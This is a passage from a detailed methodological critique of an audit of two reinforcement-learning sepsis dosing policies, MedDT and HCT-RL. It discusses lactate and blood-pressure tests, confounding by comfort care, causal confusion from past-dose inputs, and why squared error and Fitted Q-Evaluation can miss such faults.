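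The blood-pressure test on MIMIC-III offers a partial check because it measures the vasopressor alone. If rising lactate made MedDT cut vasopressors substantially, the vasopressor dose should climb more slowly in the scenario where lactate rises too, but the two slopes were nearly identical. The rising heart rate may have cancelled the effect of lactate, or the fall in the lactate test may have occurred mostly outside the range that this scenario covers. But most of that 15% fall may instead have been in fluid.

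A fall in fluid would be much less alarming. The test holds lactate constant for 24 hours, so at the high settings it simulates a patient who has not improved after a day of treatment. The Society of Critical Care Medicine now advises against continuing fluid simply because lactate is still raised, and some of the Boston doctors may already have held back for that reason. MedDT could have learned this from patients who were under full treatment. Separate curves for the two doses would show whether fluid fell, and Ren and Liao could draw them from the outputs they already have.

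### What the guidelines ask for

Ren and Liao treat a rising dose as the right answer because of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. In their methods, they describe the 2021 edition as recommending lactate-guided resuscitation and the adjustment of vasopressors to haemodynamic targets, such as blood pressure. When they interpret the result, they say the guidelines recommend "lactate-guided dose escalation". That is a different claim, because resuscitation includes fluid and the target for vasopressors is a blood pressure.

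The 2021 edition set that target at a MAP of 65 mmHg or higher, as Prescott and colleagues recount. Their 2026 edition, published a few months before the audit, adds a remark that doctors should adjust vasopressors to keep MAP within a range around 65 mmHg, such as 5 mmHg either way. None of its vasopressor recommendations bases the dose on lactate. If a patient's blood pressure is adequate but the tissues still seem short of blood and the heart is pumping poorly, the guideline suggests a drug that strengthens the heartbeat.

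Lactate is more closely connected with fluid. Prescott and colleagues write that doctors should consider fluid even when lactate is only between 2 and 4 mmol/L. In the treatment bundle that De Pascale and colleagues review, doctors start fluid quickly if lactate is 4 mmol/L or more, and start a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low during or after the fluid.

Trial evidence for lactate as a treatment target is mixed. De Pascale and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Jansen and colleagues in which a strategy of lowering lactate over the first eight hours in intensive care reduced deaths. A later trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, compared treatment guided by lactate with treatment guided by capillary refill time, the time skin takes to regain its colour after being pressed. The refill-time group had less organ dysfunction after three days and fewer deaths, though chance could explain the difference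 in deaths. In ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, a personalised strategy aimed at normal refill time did better than standard care on a combined measure of deaths, time on organ support and length of hospital stay.

Continuing treatment to bring lactate down may also do harm. Bakker and Singer (2026), in *How to use lactate levels to guide septic shock resuscitation*, discuss a later analysis of patients in the lactate group of ANDROMEDA-SHOCK. Among those whose lactate had not returned to normal, or had fallen by less than 20%, after two hours, patients whose doctors continued the treatment protocol seemed to do worse. The researchers did not plan this comparison before the trial, so it is only suggestive, but the physiology makes it plausible. In sepsis, adrenaline makes muscle release lactate even when oxygen is plentiful, and damaged cell machinery can keep lactate high after blood flow has recovered.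 When lactate stays high despite treatment, Bakker and Singer recommend that doctors look for another cause, such as a missed infection, a drug effect or a bowel that isn't getting enough blood.

On this evidence, a policy that followed the guidelines would give more fluid for a high lactate early on and keep the vasopressor dose roughly level while blood pressure stayed the same. If MedDT's fall was in the vasopressor dose, it would still depart from the guidelines, because they don't recommend cutting the drug for high lactate in a patient under full treatment. HCT-RL's steady rise isn't clearly correct either. It continues to the most extreme lactate values whatever the patient's blood pressure, and Bakker and Singer warn about this kind of response, although a 10% increase is small.

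The blood-pressure test has a similar problem. A policy that set the vasopressor dose by MAP alone would recommend the same dose in both scenarios, score zero and fail, even though it followed the guideline's instruction on vasopressors literally. A doctor would no doubt treat the collapsing patient more urgently, but partly by giving fluid and other drugs and looking for a cause, which the score leaves out.

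Extra vasopressor is not always the safer mistake either. Prescott and colleagues describe a trial in 2,463 patients aged 65 or older that compared a MAP target of 60–65 mmHg with usual care. Patients with the lower target received less vasopressor, and 41.0% of them died within 90 days, compared with 43.8% under usual care. A more recent trial in 518 older patients found more deaths with a target of 80–85 mmHg than with 65–70 mmHg. The guidelines are also an uncertain standard for correct treatment. *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice* (Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond, 2026) reports that only a minority of the recommendations have randomised trials behind them.

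### The patients that the lactate test creates

A test patient might have a mild infection, stable blood pressure and no vasopressor all day. At the top lactate setting, MedDT receives that patient's record with extreme lactate for 24 hours, but with the blood pressure and lack of vasopressors unchanged. Few real patients have records like this. Some who do are probably in comfort care, and others have high lactate for a reason that vasopressors don't treat, such as a failing liver. A low dose is a reasonable prediction for either group, so MedDT's answer may reflect the unusual combination of inputs more than any general rule about lactate.

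This contradiction doesn't arise for HCT-RL, because its input leaves out past doses. The test is therefore harder on MedDT than on HCT-RL. Ren and Liao acknowledge that their tests assume a biomarker can change independently of the others, but they don't discuss past doses in that context. A fairer test would change lactate only within the range seen in real patients with similar doses and otherwise similar values.

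Some of the lactate levels tested may be physically impossible, because lactate can't fall below zero and a few very high values inflate its standard deviation. If the average in the data were 2.5 mmol/L and the standard deviation 2 (invented figures), the 15 levels would run from −1.5 to 12.5 and two of them would be negative. Ren and Liao don't give the real average or standard deviation, or mention any transformation that would avoid the problem. Impossible values could matter because every change is expressed as a percentage of the response at the lowest level. If MedDT recommended unusually high doses at an impossible lactate value, ordinary doses at realistic values would look like a fall in dose.

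### Which return MedDT received

MedDT also needs a return as input, and its recommendation depends on the return entered. Ren and Liao don't state how they defined the reward or what return they entered during the tests. They could have entered a high return for every patient, in effect asking for survival, or each patient's actual return.

The invented figures from the discussion of comfort care show how much this could change. In that example, 5 of 100 patients with moderate lactate and 40 of 100 with severe lactate were in comfort care with a dose of zero, while the fully treated patients received 0.20 and 0.30. Suppose now that everyone in comfort care dies, along with 10 of the fully treated moderate patients and 15 of the fully treated severe ones. The average doses are then:

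| | Patients who survived | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate lactate | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Severe lactate | 0.30 | 0.08 |

If MedDT had learned these averages, it would raise the dose as lactate rose when the user asked for survival, and lower the dose as lactate rose when the input implied death. If Ren and Liao used the recorded returns, some of the fall in MedDT's dose could accurately describe how doctors had treated patients who died. No one would use the model that way at the bedside, where users would ask for a good outcome. A fall that persisted with a high return would be far more worrying, because it would mean asking for survival had failed to filter out the comfort-care doses. Running the test with both a high and a low return would distinguish these cases without retraining.

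### Whether comfort care was the cause

Ren and Liao's explanation is that comfort care lowered the doses recorded at severe lactate levels, and that MedDT learned this link because its inputs include past doses. They tested neither claim, as they did not retrain MedDT without the comfort-care patients or train a version without past doses.

They also don't say whether they kept the AI Clinician's rule for excluding probable treatment withdrawals. If they kept it, the rule had already removed many of the stays they blame, and the cause must be the withdrawals it misses or something else. If they left it out, this standard precaution might have been enough to prevent the fault.

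Retraining MedDT on records cut short at the first comfort-care order would test only the first part. To test both parts, researchers could train it with and without past doses, on both the full and the shortened records. If past doses are necessary, removing them from the model's input should shrink the fall on the full records. If the fall persisted in all four versions, that would suggest it comes from how the test constructs its patients, or from some other regularity in how doctors treat people with high lactate.

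Using a single seed is another reason for caution. The creatinine results show how far one seed can stray from the average, and the lactate curve could vary as much or more. Ren and Liao say the variability of the lactate and blood-pressure results across seeds needs more investigation. They had already trained all five versions of each model, so repeating those tests would take little extra work.

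### The check on MIMIC-IV

Ren and Liao present the MIMIC-IV results as external validation and conclude that toxic mimicry gets worse when a model moves to new data. However, they report no MIMIC-IV result for the lactate test, the test that defines toxic mimicry, and do not explain why.

Ren and Liao write that MedDT's sensitivity to creatinine increased to 0.10 on MIMIC-IV, but that figure comes from one seed. Over all five seeds, the average barely changed, from 0.060 to 0.062, although the standard deviation rose from 0.006 to 0.028. The gap between the models widened mostly because HCT-RL's sensitivity fell to about a tenth of its earlier value. Ren and Liao attribute this drop to HCT-RL's grounding in physiology, but a model can also become less sensitive because it responds less to its inputs in general.

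When blood pressure fell, MedDT recommended up to 0.12 less vasopressor if heart rate and lactate also rose than if the pressure fell alone, while HCT-RL recommended 0.04 to 0.12 more. This is the study's most direct evidence of a model giving less vasopressor to a patient who looks sicker, but it again comes from a single seed. Because heart rate and lactate change together, it also doesn't show which of them lowered the dose.

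MIMIC-IV is also not fully separate from the training data, though it is called "external". Version 3.1, which Ren and Liao used, covers patients admitted between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). MIMIC-III ends in 2012, and both databases contain the same admissions from 2008 to 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2022, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*). The curators gave every patient a new identifier in MIMIC-IV, so researchers can't use identifiers to find and remove the duplicates.

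Some of the MIMIC-IV patients may therefore have been in the training set. Ren and Liao don't mention the overlap. The simplest remedy would be to test only on patients admitted from 2014 onwards, since MIMIC-IV gives an approximate period of admission and MIMIC-III doesn't cover those years. Another would be to train on the subset that Johnson, Pollard and Mark prepared of MIMIC-III patients who are absent from MIMIC-IV. But deaths are over-represented in that subset, which is a serious drawback for a study of how models learn from dying patients. This is because the subset leaves out 6,636 people who also had a hospital stay in MIMIC-IV, and only survivors can come back.

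Even with a clean split, the results might not hold at other hospitals. Ren and Liao's stated limitations include using data from a single medical centre and auditing only two models, and they note that a different patient population could change the results.

They also accept that their tests can't establish whether a policy improves survival. In their view, a policy that passes would still need a prospective clinical study, which follows new patients, and one that fails is incompatible with safe deployment. The second claim is too strong for the tests as they stand, because a policy that set vasopressors strictly by blood pressure would fail too.

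## Why a model that sees past actions copies them

Ren and Liao blame MedDT's failures on "action leakage". The model's inputs include the doses a patient has already received, so it can copy those doses without taking enough account of the patient's condition. Ren and Liao didn't test this explanation. It comes from earlier experiments with video games, simulated robots and driving, in which some imitation policies did worse when they received more information about what the expert had just done.

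### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two identical neural networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One receives a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well on the recordings. On the road, the network with the masked dashboard brakes for pedestrians, but the other brakes only if the light is already on, because it has learned to treat the light as the cause of braking rather than an effect.

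The experiments used five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task, one policy received the usual observations and another also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the game screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policy without the extra input approached the expert's score, while the policy with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored lower in play.

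De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's past path predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only 54% as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though both collision figures varied widely. De Haan and colleagues interpret these results as causal confusion, an explanation Wang and colleagues hadn't given.

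De Haan and colleagues could not tell from the recordings alone which inputs mattered. In MountainCar, the expert's previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the next one, while the two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71. After they accounted for the preceding state and action, all three carried less than 0.03 bits. To find the real causes, they had to either let policies act or ask the expert what to do in selected situations. Neither is easy in intensive care, where researchers can't try out policies on patients and can question today's doctors only about hypothetical cases.

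### Copycat agents

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that many reported cases of causal confusion come from policies taking the shortcut of repeating the previous action. Suppose a recorded driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the last action predicts every moment of the recording correctly except the one when the driver pulls away. If that policy controlled the waiting car, the car would never move. Wen and colleagues expect policies to learn this shortcut wherever the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the previous action from its inputs.

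Wen and colleagues tested the idea on six simulated robots. Each policy received the positions of the robot's joints at two successive moments but not their speeds. They then measured how well a separate network could predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. On the Hopper robot, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator, so the imitator's actions were much easier to predict from its past ones. The imitator was also more predictable than the expert on the other five robots. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some running robots never started to run.

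### Why training rewards the shortcut

Vasopressor doses probably meet both of Wen and colleagues' conditions. MedDT receives past doses directly, so it doesn't have to infer them. The doses also contain long runs of the same value. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), doctors seldom gave vasopressors except to patients with very high organ-failure scores, so the most common dose sequence is presumably all zeros.

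Suppose a patient receives norepinephrine at 0.10 for ten blocks and at 0.20 for the next ten. A model that repeats the last dose makes one error of 0.10 in 19 predictions, for a mean squared error of about 0.0005. A second model predicts the dose from blood pressure and lactate and is off by 0.03 every time, for a mean squared error of 0.0009. Training would favour the first model, although it misses the only dose change the doctor made.

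The shortcut does more damage once a policy controls the dose, because its own choices become its inputs. If the woman with pneumonia gets worse and the policy repeats 0.10, the next block's input contains another 0.10, which again predicts 0.10. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the same problem in driving as "latching", where a robot that begins to brake keeps braking. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that training covers the states in the expert's demonstrations but not those that arise from a policy's own mistakes. In the hospital records, patients with hours of low pressure and an unchanged dose may include many whose doctors had decided not to escalate treatment. By repeating the dose, the policy could therefore make the woman's record resemble theirs.

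This feedback can't explain the audit results, because Ren and Liao tested MedDT on patients' recorded doses and never fed its own recommendations back into it.

### What later experiments found

A policy that tends to repeat its past actions doesn't always perform worse. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability measurement on three robot tasks. Policies that minimize squared error, as MedDT does, still depended on their previous actions more than the expert did. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, depended on them less, and their actions were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable from the past than the expert's. Yet longer histories clearly hurt only the diffusion policies.

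In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies and found that long histories did less harm than earlier researchers had claimed. Long histories did no harm in a simple lifting task. In two harder tasks, performance fell with longer histories when demonstrations were scarce, but the drop shrank as the data grew. The choice of network also mattered, as the transformer that Torne and colleagues had used often failed with long histories. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that policies with long histories overfit small datasets, and they note that nobody has yet tested rigorously how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

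*BPP* (2026) reports that most high-performing robot policies still use only the current observation, and that long histories contain misleading patterns other than past actions. Because MedDT minimizes squared error, this later work makes it plausible that MedDT copies past actions, but it doesn't support a general rule that past actions do harm. None of the experiments involved patients.

### Repeating a dose and reversing a response

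Copying the last dose can't by itself explain why MedDT recommended less treatment as lactate rose. Suppose that a model's dose is a weighted average of the last dose and a dose based on the patient's current state:

$$\hat a_t=w\,a_{t-1}+(1-w)\,g(s_t)$$

If *w* is 1, the model only copies, and a change in lactate has no effect. If *w* is 0.9 and the state-based dose *g* rises by 0.10, the recommendation rises by 0.01. Copying makes the response to lactate smaller but doesn't reverse it. If the recommendation falls when lactate rises, the model must have learned that higher lactate goes with lower doses.

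Past doses can contribute to that in another way, because a dose already cut to zero may reveal a comfort-care decision that no other input contains. In the invented figures below, every patient has low blood pressure. Doctors give all their fully treated patients more vasopressor when lactate is severe than when it is moderate:

| Last dose | Next dose, moderate lactate | Next dose, severe lactate |
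|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 100 in comfort care at 0, the rest start at 0.10: average 0.095 | 80 of 100 in comfort care at 0, the rest start at 0.20: average 0.04 |
| 0.20 | All 100 stay at 0.20: average 0.20 | 5 of 100 move to comfort care at 0, the rest go up to 0.30: average 0.285 |

As lactate rises, a model that learned these averages would raise the dose for patients already on the drug but lower it from 0.095 to 0.04 for patients off the drug. The risk is greatest for someone whose shock returns after doctors have weaned her off norepinephrine, because her record resembles that of a dying patient. If Ren and Liao's explanation is right, MedDT's fall in treatment should occur mainly in patients whose recorded vasopressor dose was zero. They could check this by plotting separate lactate curves for patients on and off the drug.

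The two faults also need different remedies. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the inputs included the real causes of the expert's actions, but the policy relied on the wrong inputs. The hospital records don't include the comfort-care decision at all. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats hidden confounders as a separate problem from causal confusion for this reason. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* disputes the causal account of latching. It attributes the problem to the gap between the situations in the training data and those the policy creates, but accepts that an unobserved confounder would cause poor performance even with unlimited data. More records with frequent dose changes might therefore reduce repetition, but they wouldn't correct a reversed response if they also lacked the comfort-care decision.

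Ren and Liao don't make this distinction. Their results for MedDT fit the two faults as follows:

| Audit result | Repeating the last dose | Reversed response to lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Doses change when creatinine changes | Doesn't fit, since a pure copy would not respond | No bearing |
| Treatment falls as lactate rises | Doesn't fit, since the curve would be flat | Fits |
| On MIMIC-III, vasopressor slopes are about equal with and without rising heart rate and lactate | Fits if both slopes are near zero | Fits only if the response to heart rate cancels it |
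| On MIMIC-IV, vasopressor dose is lower when heart rate and lactate also rise | Doesn't fit | Fits, though heart rate could be the cause |

Only the MIMIC-III blood-pressure result fits repetition, and Ren and Liao don't report the slopes needed to confirm it. Two steep, equal slopes would mean that MedDT responded to blood pressure and ignored the other signs of collapse, which is a different fault from copying. A more direct test would change only the past doses. If MedDT's recommendation changed almost one for one with them, the model would be copying. MedDT could show both copying and reversal, but the audit provides better evidence of reversal.

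### When a model's own doses become evidence

Another problem arises when a policy acts for itself and some fact is hidden from it. In an example by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices doesn't know the location, so it picks a box at random. But it then predicts a prize with certainty, because every box that the expert opened had one:

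$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\tfrac12$$

The first probability is correct after watching the expert choose box *a*. The second is correct when someone without the expert's knowledge picks it, which is the meaning of "do". Ortega and colleagues use the term "self-delusion" for confusing the two. To avoid it, a model has to learn about the hidden fact θ only from the result *o* of its action:

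$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

For an expert's action, the right-hand side would also include P(*a* | θ), the probability that the expert would choose *a* if θ were true.

The mistake can grow over time. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model counts its own choice of machine 3 as if the expert had made it, the odds that machine 3 is the best rise sixfold. A losing pull then cuts those odds to a third, so they still double overall. In two of three runs, the model mostly stuck to a wrong machine. When the researchers stopped counting the model's own choices as evidence, it ended mostly on the best machine in all three runs. Three runs only illustrate the effect, but the arithmetic explains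 why the mistake persists.

In dosing, the hidden fact could be that the patient is in comfort care. Suppose that 10% of patients with certain measurements are in comfort care and get no vasopressor, and that doctors also give none to 5% of the rest. If a doctor gives no vasopressor, the probability that the patient is in comfort care rises from 10% to 69%, but it should stay at 10% if the model makes that choice. A model that treats its own choices like a doctor's could recommend no vasopressor once by mistake and then keep doing so, because its own recommendation makes the patient look as if she were in comfort care.

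How much this matters depends on who chooses the dose. If doctors choose it and the model only advises, past doses still reflect what the doctors know. If the doctors usually follow that advice, past doses also reflect the model's earlier output.

The argument also applies to the return that a user enters into MedDT. Ortega and colleagues warn that asking for a desired outcome can mislead a model about hidden facts. Entering a high return helps filter out comfort-care doses, but the patients who survived may also have been less ill in ways the records don't show. The model could then recommend too little treatment for a sicker patient.

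Self-delusion is hard to prevent with old records. In the training method that Ortega and colleagues propose, the model chooses an action, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then says what they would have done. In a fixed dataset, the rest of a patient's record no longer applies once the model chooses a different dose. Ortega and colleagues described learning from such data as an open problem, which more data of the same kind would not solve. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recovers an expert's policy by assuming, among other things, that hidden disturbances lose their influence after a limited number of steps and add to the action. A comfort-care decision would fit these assumptions poorly, because it usually lasts until death and replaces the dose altogether.

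### The case for and against hiding past doses

Removing past doses from the inputs, as HCT-RL does, makes them harder to copy and prevents a policy from treating its own doses as evidence. But the current dose is clinically important. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) defines a sepsis patient's history as both the measurements and the treatments so far. A mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg on norepinephrine at 0.05 suggests that the patient may soon manage without the drug, while the same pressure on 0.50 suggests severe shock. If a model couldn't distinguish these patients and recommended 0.275 for both, it would increase one dose more than fivefold and cut the other by almost half.

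Hiding past doses can also worsen hidden confounding for some patients. If the groups in the table above are equal in size and the model can't tell them apart, its average dose is about 0.15 for moderate lactate and 0.16 for severe. The dose rises with lactate, so the model would pass Ren and Liao's lactate test. The patient whose shock has returned gets 0.16, much closer to the 0.20 she needs than the earlier 0.04. But the test would not detect a large new error for a patient already on the drug, who also gets 0.16 when doctors would give 0.30. The model with past doses recommended 0.285 for that patient.

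The robot experiments also support keeping some history. In five of Wen and colleagues' six tasks, policies given two moments of input did better than policies given one, despite the copying. The running robot's average reward rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert. Wen and colleagues also tried to erase information about the previous action during training. On Hopper, erasing all of it gave an average reward of 322, while erasing only the part that didn't help predict the next action gave 1,086. On the walking robot, the two methods did about equally well.

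Leaving past doses out of the inputs may not fully hide them. Wen and colleagues' policies inferred previous actions from the robots' positions, and a sudden rise in blood pressure could similarly reveal that a clinician had increased a vasopressor dose. Including an organ-failure score would reveal more, because the score includes points for the norepinephrine dose.

Adding code status to the model's inputs would address the reversed response more directly. Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion matters less when the observations already identify the hidden fact. With a reliable comfort-care entry, a model could distinguish a dying patient from one whose shock had returned, even if both had a last dose of zero. It could still learn to repeat the last dose, because doses would change as slowly as before.

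## Why prediction error and estimated policy value miss the fault

MedDT failed every test in the audit but scored better than HCT-RL on the two measures that researchers usually report. Its mean squared error on test patients was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL. Fitted Q-Evaluation (FQE), which estimates from past records how well a new policy would do, gave MedDT a value of 65.29 ± 1.10 and HCT-RL 63.43 ± 0.84. Squared error measures only how closely a policy imitates clinicians, as Ren and Liao argue. They argue the same about FQE, but FQE estimates patients' outcomes, so it could in principle have detected the fault, and its failure to do so needs a different explanation.

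### How far apart the scores are

The large gap in squared error is unsurprising, because MedDT is trained only to reduce this error. HCT-RL is trained for other aims as well, and its imitation term weights errors on non-zero doses 21 times as heavily as errors on zero doses.

The gap in FQE is 1.86 points, and Ren and Liao don't explain what the ± figures mean. Each value comes from a single trained version of its model, so the ± figures can't be the spread across the five seeds. If they are independent standard errors, the gap has a standard error of about 1.4, and a difference this size could easily arise by chance. If they show how much FQE varies when repeated on the same model, the gap may be reliable for these two trained models but could change with another seed. Ren and Liao call MedDT's value higher in their results but call the two values comparable in their discussion.

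The gap is also hard to interpret because they don't define the reward. If they used the AI Clinician's reward of plus 100 for survival and minus 100 for death, 1.86 points would correspond to a survival difference of about 0.9 percentage points, ignoring the discount factor. They also don't report the average return of the clinicians' own treatment, so readers can't tell whether either policy is estimated to improve on it.

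### How squared error favours the lower dose

In the invented example of comfort care, 60 of the 100 patients with severe lactate received a dose of 0.30 and the other 40, in comfort care, received none. The table compares three ways of predicting these doses. The last assumes that 30 of the 40 had already stopped the drug in an earlier block and 10 are stopping it now, and that the model can see the previous dose:

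| Prediction | Squared error, all 100 patients | Squared error, the 60 fully treated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 for everyone | 0.0360 | 0 |
| 0.18 for everyone | 0.0216 | 0.0144 |
| 0 if the drug has already stopped, otherwise 0.257 | 0.0077 | 0.0018 |

Across all 100 patients, the correct dose for full treatment has the worst score. A model given past doses scores best because it can identify most of the comfort-care patients by their zero doses. It would also give the wrong dose to a patient whose shock had returned, but this example contains no such patient, so that error doesn't affect its score.

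The preference for a lower dose doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If a share *p* of patients are in comfort care and the others receive a dose *d*, predicting *d* for everyone has an error of *pd*², while predicting the average has an error of *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². The difference is

$$p\,d^2-p(1-p)\,d^2=p^2d^2$$

This is positive whenever any patient is in comfort care, so even a small share of such patients makes a dose that is slightly too low score better than the right one.

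Measuring the error only in fully treated patients would remove this preference, but the fault could still be too small to notice in the average. If 2% of rows had severe lactate, recommending 0.18 instead of 0.30 in those rows would add at most 0.0003 to the overall error, about 3% of MedDT's score. To detect the fault, researchers would need to report the error separately for fully treated patients with severe lactate. The code-status entries in MIMIC could identify many of them.

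A simple baseline would also help readers interpret the 0.0098, since a rule that repeats the last dose might score nearly as well as MedDT. Ren and Liao don't report such a comparison. Luo and colleagues found that many studies of treatment policies leave out simple baselines, such as random policies and ordinary supervised learning.

### What Fitted Q-Evaluation estimates

FQE works with a quantity *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected total reward if a patient in state *s* receives dose *a* now and the policy π chooses every later dose. This total is the reward in the current block plus the discounted value of what follows:

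$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))\,\right]$$

Here *s′* is the patient's next state. FQE estimates *Q* from the records in five steps:

1. Start with a rough guess for *Q*, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded block, add the recorded reward to the discounted guess for the next state, using the dose that the policy would give there.
3. Train a network to predict these sums from the recorded state and the recorded dose.
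4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.
5. Average *Q* over the patients' first states, using the policy's dose in each.

Suppose the only reward is 1 for survival, with no discounting. Among patients who reach a certain state in their last block, 80% survive on a dose of 0.30 and 50% survive on 0.10. FQE first learns these two figures. It then moves back one block, to a patient who is about to enter that state and whose doctor then gave 0.10. If the policy would have given 0.30, FQE assigns her an 80% chance of survival, whether or not she survived.

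Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) does not compare the policy's dose with the clinician's dose for the same patient. A policy that disagrees with the clinicians gets a higher value if patients on its preferred doses did better. Ren and Liao are therefore wrong to describe FQE as a measure of imitation.

Prediction error and estimated value are still indirectly connected. A policy that stays close to the recorded doses mostly avoids the unreliable estimates for rare doses, and its estimated value stays close to the average return in the records. MedDT imitates the recorded doses closely, so its estimated value of 65.29 is probably near that average.

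MedDT also complicates the method, because it takes past doses and a return as inputs, while *Q* in Ren and Liao's formula takes only a state and a dose. Two patients with identical measurements now but different past doses would have the same *Q* for a given dose, even if MedDT's later doses for them differed. Ren and Liao don't explain how they handled this.

### Which way the bias runs

After adjusting for the recorded state, FQE attributes differences in outcome to the doses. That attribution is wrong when the state omits comfort care. Suppose, as before, that all 40 comfort-care patients die, along with 15 of the 60 who are fully treated. Survival is then 75% among patients given a dose of 0.30 and 0% among those given none. FQE would estimate that stopping the drug lowers survival by 75 percentage points, although the comfort-care patients might have died whatever their doctors did.

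This bias lowers the estimated value of a policy that imitates withdrawal. No patient in the example received 0.18, but if the network interpolated linearly between the two doses, it would estimate 45% survival at that dose. Squared error is lower for 0.18 than for 0.30, but FQE would give 0.30 a much higher value. Comfort care alone therefore can't explain why FQE failed to penalise MedDT.

One possible reason is a second bias in the opposite direction. In the table of deaths at the start, the vasopressor helped, even though 41% of treated patients died, compared with 20% of untreated patients. If the data omitted part of how sick the patients were, FQE would favour withholding the drug. Withholding would still look safer after adding up to 35 comfort-care patients, all of whom die, to the untreated group, but with 36 or more it would look more dangerous.

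The direction of the overall bias therefore depends on how many withdrawals the data contain, which nobody has counted for Ren and Liao's dataset. If they kept the AI Clinician's exclusion rule, they removed many of the deaths that would have made stopping treatment look harmful. The rule was meant to keep the policy from learning withdrawal, but in that case it would also have made FQE less likely to detect withdrawal if the policy learned it anyway.

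The undefined reward could matter as much. Luo and colleagues describe sepsis studies whose rewards combine survival with clinical risk scores. Stopping norepinephrine immediately lowers the usual organ-failure score by at least two points, even if the patient's blood pressure then collapses. If the reward rises when the score falls, stopping the drug would increase it, and only a large enough penalty for the patient's later death would outweigh that increase.

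FQE could also have missed the fault because it affects few patients. If MedDT's low doses reduced survival by 10 percentage points in 2% of patients, overall survival would fall by 0.2 points. On the AI Clinician's scale, that would change the policy's value by 0.4, less than half of the ± 1.10 that Ren and Liao report.

Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records from MIMIC-III and found that the apparent performance of reinforcement-learning methods varied significantly with the evaluation method and the definition of the problem, including the reward. Under some combinations, a random policy scored better than the trained ones. MedDT's small lead of 1.86 points over HCT-RL comes from one evaluation method with an unspecified reward, so it is weak evidence that MedDT would treat patients better.

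### Evaluation when the records omit a reason

*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) formalizes this problem by dividing a patient's state into an observed part *x* and an unobserved part *u*. The policy that produced the records depends on both, but the new policy depends only on *x*. In intensive care, *u* would include whether the patient is in comfort care.

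Standard evaluation requires *sequential ignorability*, which means that, given a patient's recorded history, the clinician's choice must carry no further information about how the patient would fare under each possible treatment. Comfort care breaks this condition, because a dose of zero can be a sign that the patient is dying. Doctors also rely on what they see and hear at the bedside. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, argue that observational data almost always violate the condition when the rule behind the decisions is unknown. Neither modelling outcomes, as FQE does, nor giving some patients more weight than others can correct the resulting bias.

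Namkoong and colleagues also show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. As a rough illustration, suppose an unrecorded factor distorts the estimated probability of each decision by 10%, always in the same direction. With one decision per four-hour block, the distortions multiply to a factor of about 1.8 after 6 blocks and 5.6 after 18.

Policies are easier to compare if the hidden factor affects only one decision. In a simulated sepsis example, Namkoong and colleagues assume that it affects whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival, and that the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. Undiagnosed heart failure could be such a factor, because it can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and also worsen the outcome. Under these assumptions, their method gave limits on policy value that were narrow enough to choose between policies. Comfort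 care doesn't fit the assumptions, because the decision can come at any time and then determines every later dose.

A *sensitivity analysis* replaces the single estimate with a range. The analyst sets a limit on how strongly the hidden factor could matter, then calculates every policy value consistent with that limit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the estimate is reliable despite the confounding if the range is narrow, but that the hidden factor could account for the apparent effect if the range is wide.

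Suppose an analyst wants to know how many of the 100 patients with severe lactate would survive if all of them received 0.30. Of the 60 who did receive it, 45 survived. Nobody knows what would have happened to the other 40, so the answer could be anything from 45 to 85. FQE's estimate would be 75, because it assumes that the 40 would have survived at the same rate as the 60. If doctors judged that treatment could have saved at most 4 of the 40, the range would shrink to between 45 and 49, and FQE's estimate would be far above it.

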